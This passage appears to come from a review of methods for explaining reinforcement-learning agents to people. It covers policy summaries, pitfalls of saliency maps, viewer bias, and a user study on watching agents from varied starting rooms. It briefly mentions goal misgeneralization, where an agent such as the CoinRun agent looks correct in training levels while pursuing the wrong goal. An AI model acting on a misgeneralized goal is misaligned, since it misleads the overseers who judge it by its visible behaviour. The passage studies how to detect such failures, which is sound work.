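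Even a randomly chosen sample may happen to be unusually helpful. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared HIGHLIGHTS with random selection and prepared 10 random summaries for a driving game and five for Pacman. Olson and colleagues did not pick their frames by hand, but all 10 frames for an agent came from a single game.

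Saliency maps do not always help, even with better frames. *GANterfactual-RL* describes an earlier study in which adding saliency maps to HIGHLIGHTS summaries did not improve people's understanding of the agents. Participants who had the maps earned 37 percent of the possible points.

Colour can also mislead. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* adds the saliency score to one of the screen's three colour channels, each with a maximum brightness of 255. If a patch of sky already has a blue value of 200, a saliency score worth 100 can add only 55, so it looks weaker than the same score on a black background. The researchers switched the actor's map from blue to green in some games to make it easier to see.

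Scaling each map to its own brightest spot can distort comparisons between agents as well as between frames. Suppose the ball scores 0.5 for both a control agent and a hint-using agent, but the hint pixels score 12 for the hint-using agent. The ball then appears at full brightness in the control agent's map and at 4 percent brightness in the hint-using agent's map, although it affects both agents' outputs equally. A common scale would correct this but might make the control agent's whole map too dark to see.

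Viewers then interpret what they see to fit a story they already have in mind. If they expect the agent to play competently, they will usually find a sensible reason for the highlighted objects. Atrey and colleagues noted that researchers often do much the same in published claims about saliency maps. Some started with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and looked for support in the map, while others saw the map first and made up an explanation to fit.

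### Watching the agent in unfamiliar places

The most successful explanation in the study by Towers and colleagues was a video of the agent playing. It worked because the researchers had chosen goals that lead to visibly different play. With goal misgeneralization, the agent's play in the training levels looks right, so video from those levels would not help.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) tested whether watching an agent from more varied starting points helps people. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting in the same room, and it usually failed when it started in one particular other room. Each participant watched 10 videos of one of three kinds. Some saw random examples of ordinary play, and others saw ordinary play that included moments when the agent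 strongly preferred one action. The third group saw videos in which a separate program steered the agent to a random reachable place before the agent took control.

In one task, participants saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its actual behaviour from three videos. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Videos watched beforehand | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random ordinary play | 4% |
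| Ordinary play with decisive moments | 15% |
| Play from varied places | 36% |

Each group had only 10 people, but those who watched ordinary play scored 4 percent, far below the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing, so watching it misled them. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded, and Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Showing the agent from varied starting places removed this false impression, but people still scored barely above chance.

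In a second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting point. Those who had watched varied play were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 63 and 64 percent for the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

Starting the CoinRun agent from new places would not have exposed its goal, because the coin would still have been at the right-hand end of every ordinary level.
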